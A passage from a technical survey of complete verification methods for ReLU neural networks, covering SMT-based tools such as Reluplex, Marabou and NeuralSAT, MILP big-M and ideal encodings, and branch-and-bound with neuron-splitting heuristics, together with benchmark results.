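| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timeout | – | – |
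| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 violated | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 proved | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10. Far-away intruder, another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 questions on networks with 300 ReLUs, whereas NeVer had handled networks with 20. For every property, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged at most 69, far below the number of ReLUs. Running time varied widely with the size of the input region. Property 3 took about 11 minutes per network, while property 7, which covers a much larger region, timed out. Proving local robustness around one test point took 6 seconds for ε = 0.01 and about four hours for ε = 0.1.

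Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 counterexamples to property 2 were acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Property 2 was therefore too strict. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

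### Marabou and the sum of infeasibilities

Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time without considering the linear constraints, so simplex may immediately reverse the repair. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, point out that the algorithm can cycle between repair and reversal until it splits. Their replacement, DeepSoI, measures the total violation across all the ReLUs and tries to reduce it.

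DeepSoI starts from a solution of Planet's triangle relaxation. Inside the triangle, h is never smaller than z or 0, so the error of one ReLU is

E = min(h − z, h)

The first term is the error if the ReLU is active, and the second is the error if it is inactive. The sum of all the errors is zero only if every ReLU is computed correctly, in which case the solution is a real counterexample.

The sum is hard to minimise directly because each term is the minimum of two expressions. DeepSoI therefore picks one of the two expressions for every ReLU, which makes the sum linear, and minimises it with a linear program. It then switches the expression for one randomly chosen ReLU and solves again. It always keeps a switch that lowers the total, and sometimes keeps one that raises it, with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the size of the increase. Accepting occasional increases helps the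 search escape local minima.

In the small network, suppose we ask whether f can reach 1.5. If DeepSoI picks the "active" term for both ReLUs, the total error is h1 + h2 − 2·x1. The linear program reduces this to zero, for example at (0.75, 0), and so finds a counterexample. For 2.5, the smallest total error is 0.5 for three of the four choices of terms and 2.5 for the fourth, so no counterexample exists. A larger network has too many choices to try them all, so DeepSoI stops after a few rejected switches, and the verifier splits on the ReLU that seems to affect the total most.

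Wu and colleagues tested this on 990 queries about image classifiers and networks that steer a taxiing aircraft, with an hour for each query. A version of Marabou that used only the relaxation and case splitting settled 463 queries. Adding DeepSoI, with the same initial bounds and splitting rule, raised this to 711, and the new splitting rule raised it to 730. On one taxiing network with 2,048 ReLUs, DeepSoI raised the number settled from 2 to 70 out of 90. DeepSoI probably helps mainly by finding counterexamples. In a comparison with the verifier ERAN, both tools proved most of the true properties quickly, and Marabou was clearly better on the false ones.

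Marabou began as a complete rewrite of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which DeepSoI has replaced the Reluplex procedure as the default at every step of the search. This version also makes splits faster. For each ReLU, Marabou now adds a variable a = h − z, which is never negative. It makes the ReLU active by lowering the upper bound of a to zero, and inactive by lowering the upper bound of h to zero. A split therefore adds no equation, and Marabou doesn't have to rebuild the tableau or store a copy for backtracking. This cut the running time of its simplex engine by more than half.

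The second change restores the layer structure that Reluplex had discarded. An SMT solver works on a flat list of constraints, which does not show the network's layers. Marabou 2.0 reconstructs the layers from this list and propagates bounds through them each time the search reaches a new state. It usually expresses the bounds as linear functions of earlier neurons, which makes them tighter than plain intervals. The search uses the improved bounds immediately. Marabou can also search in parallel and produce a checkable proof of an unsat answer.

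Because Marabou still accepts arbitrary constraints, it can handle systems that are not plain feedforward networks. One team used it on Decima, a neural scheduler for computing clusters, to check that users cannot get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating their resource needs. The property held for most of the job profiles examined, but Marabou found exceptions.

### Conv-Reluplex

The original Reluplex handled only fully connected layers. In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a way to apply it to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and usually shrink the result by pooling, for instance keeping the largest value in each window. Their framework runs an image through these early layers, stores the resulting features, and uses Reluplex to check the remaining fully connected layers on a box around those features. If Reluplex finds a counterexample,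 the framework works backwards through pooling and convolution to construct an image.

The box surrounds the features, not the image, which weakens both answers. An unsat answer does not prove robustness to small pixel changes, since such a change may move the features out of the box. The counterexample from a sat answer may correspond to no image, in which case the framework discards it. Any image the framework does construct can lie far from the original. The step that reverses max-pooling only lowers values, so it cannot reproduce a feature that the counterexample raised.

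The experiments are small. For one handwritten 6, Reluplex proved the classification stable for feature changes up to 0.2, and at 0.3 it found a change that made the classifier label the digit a 5. Xu and colleagues then retrained the classifier with 300 constructed images of the digits 1, 3 and 6. Its accuracy on other constructed images of these digits rose from 0 to 99.65 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary digits stayed near 95 percent. The test images came from the same procedure as the training images, so the result is little evidence of how the classifier handles other perturbations.

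Conv-Reluplex is thus more a way of generating training images than a verifier for convolutional networks. Its workaround is unnecessary, because a convolution is a linear operation that a solver can encode directly. In 2022, Wu and colleagues tested whole convolutional networks with up to 5,196 ReLUs, and Marabou with DeepSoI settled 51 of 90 queries on the largest network.

### Clause learning in NeuralSAT

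Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) argue in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that Planet and Reluplex, by moving the ReLUs into the theory solver, gave up much of what makes SMT solvers fast, above all clause learning. Their verifier, NeuralSAT, moves the choice of ReLU states back to a SAT-style engine and pairs that engine with a much stronger theory solver.

NeuralSAT has one Boolean variable per neuron, true if the neuron is active. After each guess of a variable's value, the theory solver solves a linear program and then propagates linear bounds through the network, on a GPU for larger networks. If the bounds exclude a violation, the guesses so far are contradictory. Otherwise, the bounds may show that more neurons are stable, and NeuralSAT fixes their variables without guessing.

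Duong and colleagues give an example of how a new clause arises. Suppose NeuralSAT already has four clauses:

- If neuron 1 is active, so is neuron 2.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
- If neuron 2 is active, so is neuron 4.
- Neurons 3 and 4 are not both active.

NeuralSAT's third guess was that neuron 5 is inactive, and its sixth is that neuron 1 is active. The first three clauses then force neurons 2, 4 and 3 to be active, which violates the fourth clause. NeuralSAT traces the forced steps back to the guesses and derives a new clause, ¬v1 ∨ v5, meaning that neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active. The fourth and fifth guesses did not contribute to this conflict, so NeuralSAT jumps back to the third, where neuron 5 is still inactive and the new clause immediately makes neuron 1 inactive. The clause remains valid in every other part of the search.

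NeuralSAT also restarts after 300 search nodes or 50 seconds. It drops all its guesses, keeps the learned clauses, and tries the neurons in a different order.

Duong and colleagues tested NeuralSAT with and without restarts on 60 robustness problems that they had selected to be hard, allowing 30 minutes for each. It proved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned clauses, so the difference measures only the effect of restarts. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would help little without the learned clauses, but they did not test this. In the same evaluation, α,β-CROWN, which learns no clauses, proved all 60. A verifier that learns clauses can therefore be competitive, but the experiment doesn't show how much clause learning contributes.

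In their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average learned clause mentioned 16 neurons. A clause of that length rules out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ assignments, but this count overstates how much search it saves, because nearly all of these assignments are activation patterns that no input produces and that the search would never have visited.

By 2024 NeuralSAT's developers had added parallel search and a method that exploits neuron stability, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). Ladner and colleagues report that NeuralSAT finished fourth of 13 tools in the 2026 competition.

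### Shorter clauses from proofs

Shorter clauses help more. If a contradiction appears after ten guesses, the simplest clause rules out all ten together. A search that works through a tree branch by branch would never return to that combination, so the clause saves nothing until a restart or a related query. If only two of the ten guesses caused the contradiction, a clause with just those two also removes branches the search has not reached yet.

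Finding which guesses caused a contradiction takes time. *DeepCDCL* (2024), which builds on Marabou, uses a linear programming solver to look for a smaller set of constraints that is still contradictory. This runs in a separate thread so that the main search can continue, and the resulting clauses are kept in a shared pool.

In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) instead obtain the clause from the proof of the contradiction. When a linear program has no solution, some weighted sum of its equations conflicts with the bounds on the variables. Only the bounds in this sum matter, so PICID traces each of them to its origin and puts a guess into the clause only if one of these bounds depends on it. It adapts the tracing procedure from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), where the procedure was meant to make proofs smaller.

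In the small network, for example, suppose the engine has guessed that the second ReLU is active and then that the first is inactive, and checks whether f can reach 2.5. The contradiction follows from f = h1 + h2 with h1 ≤ 0 and h2 ≤ 2. The bound on h1 comes from the guess that the first ReLU is inactive, but h2 ≤ 2 holds on the whole square. The learned clause is therefore "the first ReLU is active", which leaves out the guess about the second ReLU.

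Isac and colleagues report that PICID, which combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL, clearly outperforms existing tools that produce comparable proofs. PICID also uses parallel solving, so we can't tell from this result how much the shorter clauses help.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct measurement, although for sequences of related queries. Its version of Marabou keeps its clauses when the next query concerns the same network and a smaller input region, where every old contradiction still holds. It was up to 1.9 times faster than a version that starts each query afresh.

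## Mixed-integer linear programming encodings

A verifier can use a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs) instead of an SMT solver. MILPs are linear programs in which some variables must be integers. The MILP solver Gurobi timed out on five of the eight queries in the Reluplex comparison, but a verifier that used Gurobi was soon running 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Much of the difference came from the numbers in the encoding.

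### The big-M encoding

Take a ReLU with pre-activation z and output h, and suppose that z lies between l < 0 and u > 0 for every input in the region. The encoding adds a binary variable d, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l(1 − d)

If d = 0, the first and third inequalities force h to be 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth reduces to the known bound z ≥ l. If d = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third reduces to the known bound z ≤ u. The encoding is therefore exact. A stable neuron needs no binary variable.

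This is called a big-M encoding, after the large constant M that switches off an inequality when it should not apply. Here −l and u serve as M. These inequalities, the equations for the linear layers, the bounds on the input and the negated output condition together form a MILP that has a solution exactly when a counterexample exists.

### What the solver does

A MILP solver begins by letting each d take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program called the linear relaxation. If the relaxation has no solution, neither does the MILP, and the property holds. If every d in the solution is 0 or 1, the solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional d, creates one subproblem with d = 0 and another with d = 1, and treats each the same way. It also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that every solution of the MILP satisfies but the current fractional solution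 violates.

To see what the relaxation allows, multiply h ≤ u·d by −l/(u − l) and h ≤ z − l(1 − d) by u/(u − l). Both factors are positive and they add up to 1. In the sum of the two inequalities d cancels, which leaves

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the upper edge of the triangle that Planet used. Every point of the triangle also satisfies the four inequalities for some d between 0 and 1, so the relaxation of the big-M encoding is exactly the triangle.

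In the small network, with l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, the relaxation again gives f ≤ x1 + 2, so f ≤ 3. A solver checking whether f can reach 2.5 might find this maximum at the corner (1, 1), where d = 1 for the first ReLU and d = 1/2 for the second. It then splits on the second ReLU. Making it inactive lowers the maximum to 2, which rules out 2.5 in that branch. Making it active leaves a maximum of 3, now at (1, −1), so the solver also splits on the first ReLU and gets a maximum of 2 in both cases. The proof takes five linear programs, one more than checking each of the four activation patterns separately. The search saves work only in larger networks, where a relaxation can rule out a violation while most ReLUs are still undecided.

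### Bounds that are too wide or too narrow

An encoding of the same network with the loose bounds −10 and 10 is still exact, because the argument above needs only valid bounds. But the triangle's upper edge rises to h ≤ (z + 10)/2, and the relaxation gives f ≤ x1 + 10, so f ≤ 11. Even after the solver makes one ReLU inactive, the relaxation allows f to reach 6. Unless the solver tightens the bounds itself, it has to fix both ReLUs in every branch, which takes seven linear programs instead of five. In a network with many unstable neurons, this extra branching multiplies at every level of the search. Tight bounds also make some neurons stable, which removes their binary variables.

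Bounds that are too narrow are worse because they can make the result wrong. With bounds of −0.5 and 0.5, the third inequality caps each output at 0.5, so the solver would report that f never exceeds 1, although f(1, 0) = 2. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes an early tool, NSVerify, that used a single constant for the whole network. It notes that the method is sound and complete only if this constant is large enough.

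Several teams encoded ReLU networks as MILPs in 2017 and 2018, including Lomuscio and Maganti (NSVerify), Cheng and colleagues, Fischetti and Jo, and Dutta and colleagues. To compute the range of a network's outputs, Dutta and colleagues combined the solver with a local search. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018) describes this combination as more efficient than several alternatives. Of these four teams, only Fischetti and Jo used separate lower and upper bounds. The others replaced l and u by −M and M, with M the larger of −l and u. For a neuron with z between −0.1 and 5, the bounds become −5 and 5. At z = 0 the triangle relaxation then allows an output of up to 2.5, compared with about 0.1 under the separate bounds.

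### Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake's study

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, kept the big-M encoding and focused on the bounds. Their verifier uses separate values for l and u and computes them only over the small box around the given image, not over all possible images. It tightens the bounds progressively, starting with interval arithmetic. If this shows that a neuron is stable, the verifier stops there, since a tighter bound would not improve the encoding. Otherwise it solves linear programs, which are slower but give tighter bounds, except in the first layer, where interval arithmetic is already exact.

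The same idea reduces the number of rival classes to consider. The encoding has a binary variable for each class that might have the highest score, and the verifier drops any class whose upper bound is below another class's lower bound.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each ingredient by removing one at a time. They tested a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs that classifies handwritten digits, with ε set to 0.1.

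| Version | Computing bounds (mean seconds) | Solving the MILP (mean seconds) | Search nodes (mean) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 3.4 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Linear programs at once, without interval arithmetic first | 7.7 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Bounds over all possible images | 1.5, plus an hour once | 56.5 | 650 | 0.5% |
| Symmetric bounds −M and M | 4,465 | 133 | 1,279 | 3.0% |

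Symmetric bounds made the verifier about 1,300 times slower, with most of the added time spent before the main search began. This is probably because the loose encoding of early layers weakens the linear programs that bound later ones, which leaves more neurons to process. On this network, the full version's bounds were enough to settle over 95 percent of the images without branching.

The comparison with Reluplex used small digit classifiers and a different task, finding the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class. The new verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster. The Reluplex times came from another team's paper, so the hardware differed, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. On the same task, with distance measured as the largest change in any pixel, the best guarantee from the incomplete verifiers was less than half the true minimum distance.

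Tjeng and colleagues then ran the verifier on whole test sets of handwritten digits and of small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), allowing 20 minutes per image. They trained or borrowed networks designed to be robust. Some were trained on adversarial examples, others with a bound on the worst-case error in the training objective. The table gives some of the results.

| Network and training | ε | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Seconds per image (mean) | Images decided |
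|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, adversarial examples | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 3.7 | 100% |
| Digits, fully connected, semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312 | 83.6% |
| Digits, convolutional, linear-programming bound | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | 100% |
| Digits, convolutional, adversarial examples | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 | 97.0% |
| Digits, larger convolutional, linear-programming bound | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 46 | 99.99% |
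| Photographs, residual, linear-programming bound | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 | 99.7% |

The number of unstable neurons predicts the running time much better than the total number of neurons. The two convolutional networks with 4,804 ReLUs have the same architecture, yet one took almost 40 times as long to verify. The hardest network had only 500 ReLUs, but most of them were unstable and the verifier could not rule out any class in advance. Zeroing 80 percent of that network's first-layer weights and 25 percent of its second-layer weights cut the undecided share from 16.5 to 3.2 percent and barely changed its accuracy.

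The residual network, with more than 100,000 ReLUs, was far larger than any that a complete verifier had handled before. However, the 99.7 percent figure overstates the verifier's performance because it includes the 73 percent of images that the network misclassified without any perturbation, which need no proof. The verifier left about 1 percent of the correctly classified images undecided.

For several of the digit classifiers, the study gave the first exact figures for adversarial accuracy, the share of test images on which no allowed change causes an error. On one network with ε = 0.4, a good gradient-based attack found errors on 39 percent of the images, but the true share was 49 percent.

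Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, point out that MILP verification performance depends on the solver as well as the encoding. Tjeng and colleagues' results support this. On the convolutional network from the first table, Gurobi decided every image, taking 3.5 seconds on average. The open-source solver Cbc averaged 19 seconds and left 0.5 percent of images undecided, and GLPK, also open source, averaged 36 seconds and left 3.8 percent undecided.

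### Stronger formulations

Better values of l and u cannot remove all of the looseness. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation based on z alone, but z is a sum of inputs that have their own bounds. At the corner (1, −1) of the small network, the first pre-activation is x1 + x2 = 0, so the true output is 0. The triangle allows any output up to 1 there, because z takes both larger and smaller values elsewhere in the square. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows that this error grows with the number of inputs. For a neuron that adds 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1, the big-M relaxation allows an output of 392 at a corner with alternating signs, where the true output is 0.

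Their alternative is ideal for a single neuron, which means that d is 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxed set. It needs no new variables. Let z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, with positive weights and each xᵢ between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. (For a negative weight, Lᵢ and Uᵢ trade places.) For every subset I of the inputs, the formulation includes

h ≤ Σ_{i in I} wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − d)) + (b + Σ_{i not in I} wᵢUᵢ)·d

If I contains all the inputs, the inequality becomes the big-M inequality h ≤ z − l(1 − d), and if I is empty, it becomes h ≤ u·d. The other subsets give new inequalities. For the first neuron of the small network, choosing I = {x2} gives h1 ≤ x2 + 1, and the same choice for the second gives h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding them yields f ≤ 2, and this bound is exact. One linear program without branching is now enough to prove that f stays below 2.5.

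The formulation has one inequality for each subset of a neuron's inputs, so a neuron with 784 inputs has 2⁷⁸⁴ inequalities, about 10²³⁶. Anderson and colleagues prove that none of them is redundant. A solver can still use them by adding only those that exclude its current fractional solution. Each inequality contains either wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − d)) or wᵢUᵢd for each input, so choosing the smaller term for every input gives the most violated inequality in time proportional to the number of inputs. An older ideal formulation avoids these inequalities but gives each neuron its own copy of its inputs, so the number of variables grows quadratically.

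Anderson and colleagues tested these formulations with Gurobi on 100 robustness questions about a small digit classifier. Gurobi with the big-M encoding and its own general-purpose cuts averaged 1,233 seconds and failed to finish 79 questions within half an hour. Replacing those cuts with the new inequalities reduced the average to 174 seconds, while the formulation with copied inputs averaged 890 seconds. On a larger network, the new inequalities lowered the average upper bound from 302 to 255 in eight seconds, and Gurobi's own cuts reached 247 but needed ten minutes. A proof would have required a bound below zero, so stronger cuts alone were far from sufficient. Anderson and colleagues note in the longer version of their paper that combining ideal formulations of each neuron does not give an ideal formulation of the network.

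Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, compromise by dividing a neuron's inputs into groups and treating the weighted sum of each group as a single input. One group gives the triangle again, and one group per input gives the tightest relaxation. With four groups, the formula above has only 16 inequalities, however many inputs the neuron has. In their experiments, formulations with few groups outperformed the existing ones. Grouping also lets a solver compute bounds for a group's sum directly and so capture connections between the inputs in it.

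### Venus and dependencies between neurons

All of these formulations describe neurons one at a time. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) presents Venus, a verifier that also looks for pairs of neurons in which the state of one determines the state of the other.

For example, if the small network's inputs are restricted to x1 between 0.1 and 1, both neurons are still unstable, since both pre-activations range from −0.9 to 2. But the pre-activations sum to 2·x1, which is at least 0.2, so the two neurons can't both be inactive. Venus detects this by setting one pre-activation to zero and bounding the other. It then adds the cut d1 + d2 ≥ 1, which removes one of the four activation patterns. In a network with n unstable neurons, each such dependency rules out a quarter of the 2ⁿ patterns.

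Dependencies also link neurons in consecutive layers. When a neuron becomes inactive, it outputs zero and stops contributing to the neurons it feeds. If its contribution to one of them was large and positive, that neuron's upper bound may fall below zero, making it inactive too. Such dependencies are rare at the start and become more common once the solver has fixed some neurons, so Venus checks for them during the search. It checks infrequently because the analysis takes time and extra cuts slow down every linear program. The best rate was roughly one check in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities the solver offered.

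Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with three other complete verifiers, with a limit of one hour per question and one day per benchmark. The table shows how many questions each verifier settled.

| Benchmark | Venus | NSVerify | Neurify | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu networks (172 questions) | 170 | 6 | 167 | 156 |
| Digits, 1,024 ReLUs (100) | 100 | 95 | 65 | 0 |
| Photographs, 2,048 ReLUs (100) | 100 | 100 | 76 | 0 |

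Dependencies explain only part of this success. Venus also splits the input region before it calls the MILP solver, computes tighter bounds than NSVerify and uses Anderson and colleagues' cuts. Botoeva and colleagues switched off the dependency analysis for the ACAS Xu networks. On the digit classifier, they tested the techniques separately. Adding dependencies to the plain big-M version cut the average time by about a third on the images that every version solved, but did not raise the number solved above 98. Adding only Anderson and colleagues' cuts saved less time on those images but solved all 100 images.

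In *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Dependency-Based Branching*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio later used dependencies to choose the splits, so that the resulting MILPs have fewer binary variables. They report a 145 percent performance gain over the best complete verifiers on the fully connected ReLU networks of the first competition. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, that year's Venus entry combined this branching with the earlier cuts.

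### MILP in current verifiers

*Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025) describes standard MILP solvers as the early approach to complete verification. Verifiers now use bound propagation for much of the work. One of the paper's examples contains the small network f, and substituting linear functions layer by layer gives the same bound of 3. This takes a few matrix multiplications and no linear program. MILP verifiers use the same technique to compute l and u, so faster propagation helps them too. The paper's own improvement is to stop computing a neuron's bounds as soon as they show it to be stable. This saves up to 40 percent of the time on large image classifiers, but little or nothing on small ones.

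The leading tools still use MILP solvers where they are suitable. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, uses a MILP formulation on smaller networks, with bounds from its own GPU-based propagation. It also applies cutting planes within that propagation. Vibecheck, which came second, also uses MILP solving. Bright, a newer verifier that came seventh, runs branch-and-bound on a GPU and can pass individual subproblems to a MILP solver under conditions the user sets. NeuralSAT uses Gurobi only for linear programs, so a tool with a Gurobi licence doesn't necessarily solve MILPs.

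Marabou has its own search and an optional MILP mode, which simplifies the query, computes bounds and then sends the whole query to Gurobi. Wu and colleagues added this mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to do well on different queries.

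## Branch-and-bound: splitting the problem until every part is decided

Reluplex, Planet and MILP solvers all bound the problem and, if the bound doesn't decide it, split the problem and bound the parts. This is branch-and-bound, which Land and Doig introduced for integer programming in 1960. Bunel and colleagues showed that these verifiers differ mainly in how they bound a subproblem, how they split it and which subproblem they take next. Treating these as separate choices let the researchers combine the best parts of existing tools.

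### The algorithm

Suppose the property is that an output f stays below a threshold t. Any combination of linear conditions on the outputs can take this form, because a few extra linear and max-pooling layers can reduce the combination to a single number.

```
open = [the whole problem]
while open is not empty:
    P = take one subproblem from open      # search order
    U = upper bound on f over P            # bounding
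    if U < t: continue                     # discard P
    x = a candidate input from P
    if f(x) >= t: return "sat", x          # counterexample
    split P into P1 and P2                 # branching
    add P1 and P2 to open
return "unsat"
```

The candidate is usually the input at which the relaxation reaches its maximum. For the small network with t = 2.5 and the triangle relaxation, the search matches the MILP solver's, except that it splits on neuron 1 first.

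| Subproblem | Upper bound | Candidate | f there | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 3 | (1, 0) | 2 | split on neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | 2 | – | – | discard |
| Neuron 1 active | 3 | (1, 1) | 2 | split on neuron 2 |
| Both active | 2 | – | – | discard |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | 2 | – | – | discard |

Three leaves settle all four activation patterns, since the first discarded subproblem contains two of them.

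### Why the search ends

The two parts of a split cover the whole subproblem, so discarding a part based on its bounds never loses a counterexample as long as the bounds are sound. Each ReLU split fixes one more neuron, so no branch has more ReLU splits than there were unstable neurons at the start.

When every neuron at a leaf is fixed, nothing remains to split, so the algorithm can get stuck unless the bound there is exact. A linear program provides this exact bound. If it is at least t, the maximiser is a real counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) uses this step to prove completeness.

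The linear program must include the inequality z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 from every split. For example, if the property is "f stays above −1", then f = 2·x1 in the leaf where both neurons are active. Without the inequalities, the minimum over the square is −2, at points where the real network outputs 0, so the verifier could neither discard the leaf nor report a counterexample. The inequalities force x1 ≥ 0, which raises the minimum to 0 and lets the verifier discard the leaf.

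A verifier can also split the input region into boxes, but a box can be halved forever. The relaxation tightens as the boxes shrink, so the search ends if the true maximum lies strictly below t, but may never end if the maximum equals t. When Bunel and colleagues use the algorithm to compute an exact optimum, they stop once the upper and lower bounds differ by less than a small tolerance.

### Earlier verifiers as special cases

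The table describes several verifiers in these terms. ReluVal and Neurify are from 2018, and Bunel and colleagues developed BaBSB and BaBSR.

| Verifier | Bounding | Splits on | Search order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | relaxation with h ≤ u in place of the triangle's upper edge | a ReLU repaired too often | no priority |
| Planet | triangle | a ReLU, without ranking | no priority |
| ReluVal | linear functions passed through the layers | an input, ranked by gradients | no priority |
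| Neurify | linear program | a ReLU, ranked by gradients | no priority |
| MILP solver | relaxed big-M encoding with cuts | a binary variable | solver's own rules |
| BaBSB | triangle, with all neuron bounds recomputed by linear programs | the input with the best estimated gain | worst bound first |
| BaBSR | triangle, with neuron bounds from faster methods | the ReLU with the best estimated gain | worst bound first |

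On 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, BaBSB settled 98.4 percent within an hour each, while Reluplex settled 79.3 percent within two hours. BaBSB reached Reluplex's success rate about 100 times faster. It spent 1.8 seconds on each subproblem, compared with 0.3 seconds for Reluplex and 0.0015 seconds for Planet, but its tighter bounds and better splits left far fewer subproblems to examine. Part of the gap comes from the linear-programming solvers, since BaBSB used Gurobi while Reluplex and Planet used the slower GLPK.

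To isolate the effect of bounding, Bunel and colleagues also built a version of branch-and-bound that recomputes the bounds of all neurons after each split. It otherwise works like Planet, using the triangle relaxation and splitting on ReLUs without ranking them. It clearly outperformed Planet on the aircraft networks.

### Splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs

Cutting the input box tightens the bounds in every layer. On the small network, halving the range of x1 proves the property with three boxes and five bounds, the same as ReLU splitting in the tree above. Halving x2 instead takes four boxes and seven bounds, so the choice of input matters. BaBSB estimates the bounds of both halves for every input and picks the input whose worse half has the best bound. On the aircraft networks, it examined about a tenth as many subproblems as a version that always halved the longest side.

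For five inputs, this takes ten quick estimates per split. A digit image has 784 inputs, so each split would take 1,568 estimates. Halving the range of a single pixel usually changes the output bound very little, and halving every pixel's range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Splitting on a ReLU can change the bound much more, because one neuron may combine many pixels.

Bunel and colleagues' results on two convolutional digit classifiers, with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs, fit this explanation. BaBSB did much worse than a MILP solver, while BaBSR beat the solver on most properties. But splitting on ReLUs was not enough by itself. Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and the version with fully recomputed bounds timed out on every easy property, while the MILP solver settled each of these within 100 seconds. On networks this large, recomputing every bound with linear programs takes more time than it saves.

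The MILP solver did slightly better than BaBSR on the hardest properties of the smaller classifier, and clearly better on artificial networks whose neurons within a layer were strongly correlated. BaBSR's estimate assumes that fixing one neuron leaves the others unchanged, which is badly wrong when they rise and fall together.

### Choosing which neuron to split

BaBSR scores all unstable neurons in one backward pass through the network. If a neuron's bias is zero, its score is

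a · (−l·u)/(u − l)

Here a measures how strongly the upper edge of the neuron's triangle affects the output bound. The fraction is the height of that edge at z = 0, where the relaxation's error is largest. In the small network both neurons score 1 · 4/4 = 1, so they tie.

A more reliable method, strong branching, computes the bounds that would result from splitting on each candidate neuron and splits on the one with the best bounds. This is too slow for networks with thousands of unstable neurons. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel et al., 2021) introduced filtered smart branching (FSB), which uses BaBSR's scores to shortlist neurons and computes fast bounds only for those. Together with parallel bounding on a GPU, FSB cut average verification times by factors of up to 50.

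Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. It passes information along the connections of the network under verification and scores each neuron. On a classifier of small photographs, it reduced the average number of branches from 579 to 286 on easy properties and from 2,494 to 995 on hard ones, compared with BaBSR. It also halved the number of branches on two larger networks that were not used in training. The subproblems produced by a split give the graph network similar inputs, so it tends to repeat a poor choice. The verifier therefore switches to a simpler rule whenever a split improves the bound too little. De Palma and colleagues report that FSB performs about as well without any training.

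Another approach uses candidate counterexamples that violate the property in the relaxation but not in the real network. The relaxation's error at such an input shows which neurons are responsible. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) multiplies each neuron's influence on the bound by the gap between the triangle's upper edge and the true ReLU output at the candidate. At the candidate (1, −1) in the small network, the gap is 1 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2, so this rule breaks BaBSR's tie.

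To motivate the rule, Li and colleagues compare a neuron with bounds −2 and 18 to one with bounds −4 and 4. At a candidate with pre-activations of 8 and 0, the gaps are 1 and 2, so the narrower neuron causes more of the error. The example shows why ranking neurons by width is a mistake, but it isn't evidence against BaBSR, because with zero biases and equal influence BaBSR would score them 1.8 and 2 and also select the narrower one.

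They tested the three rules inside α,β-CROWN. The table gives the mean number of branches, with the median in brackets.

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, deep | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) |
| Photographs, wide | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) | 19,768 (3) |
| Photographs, base | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) | 34,936 (32) |
| Digits, convolutional | 911 (0) | 996 (0) | 651 (0) |

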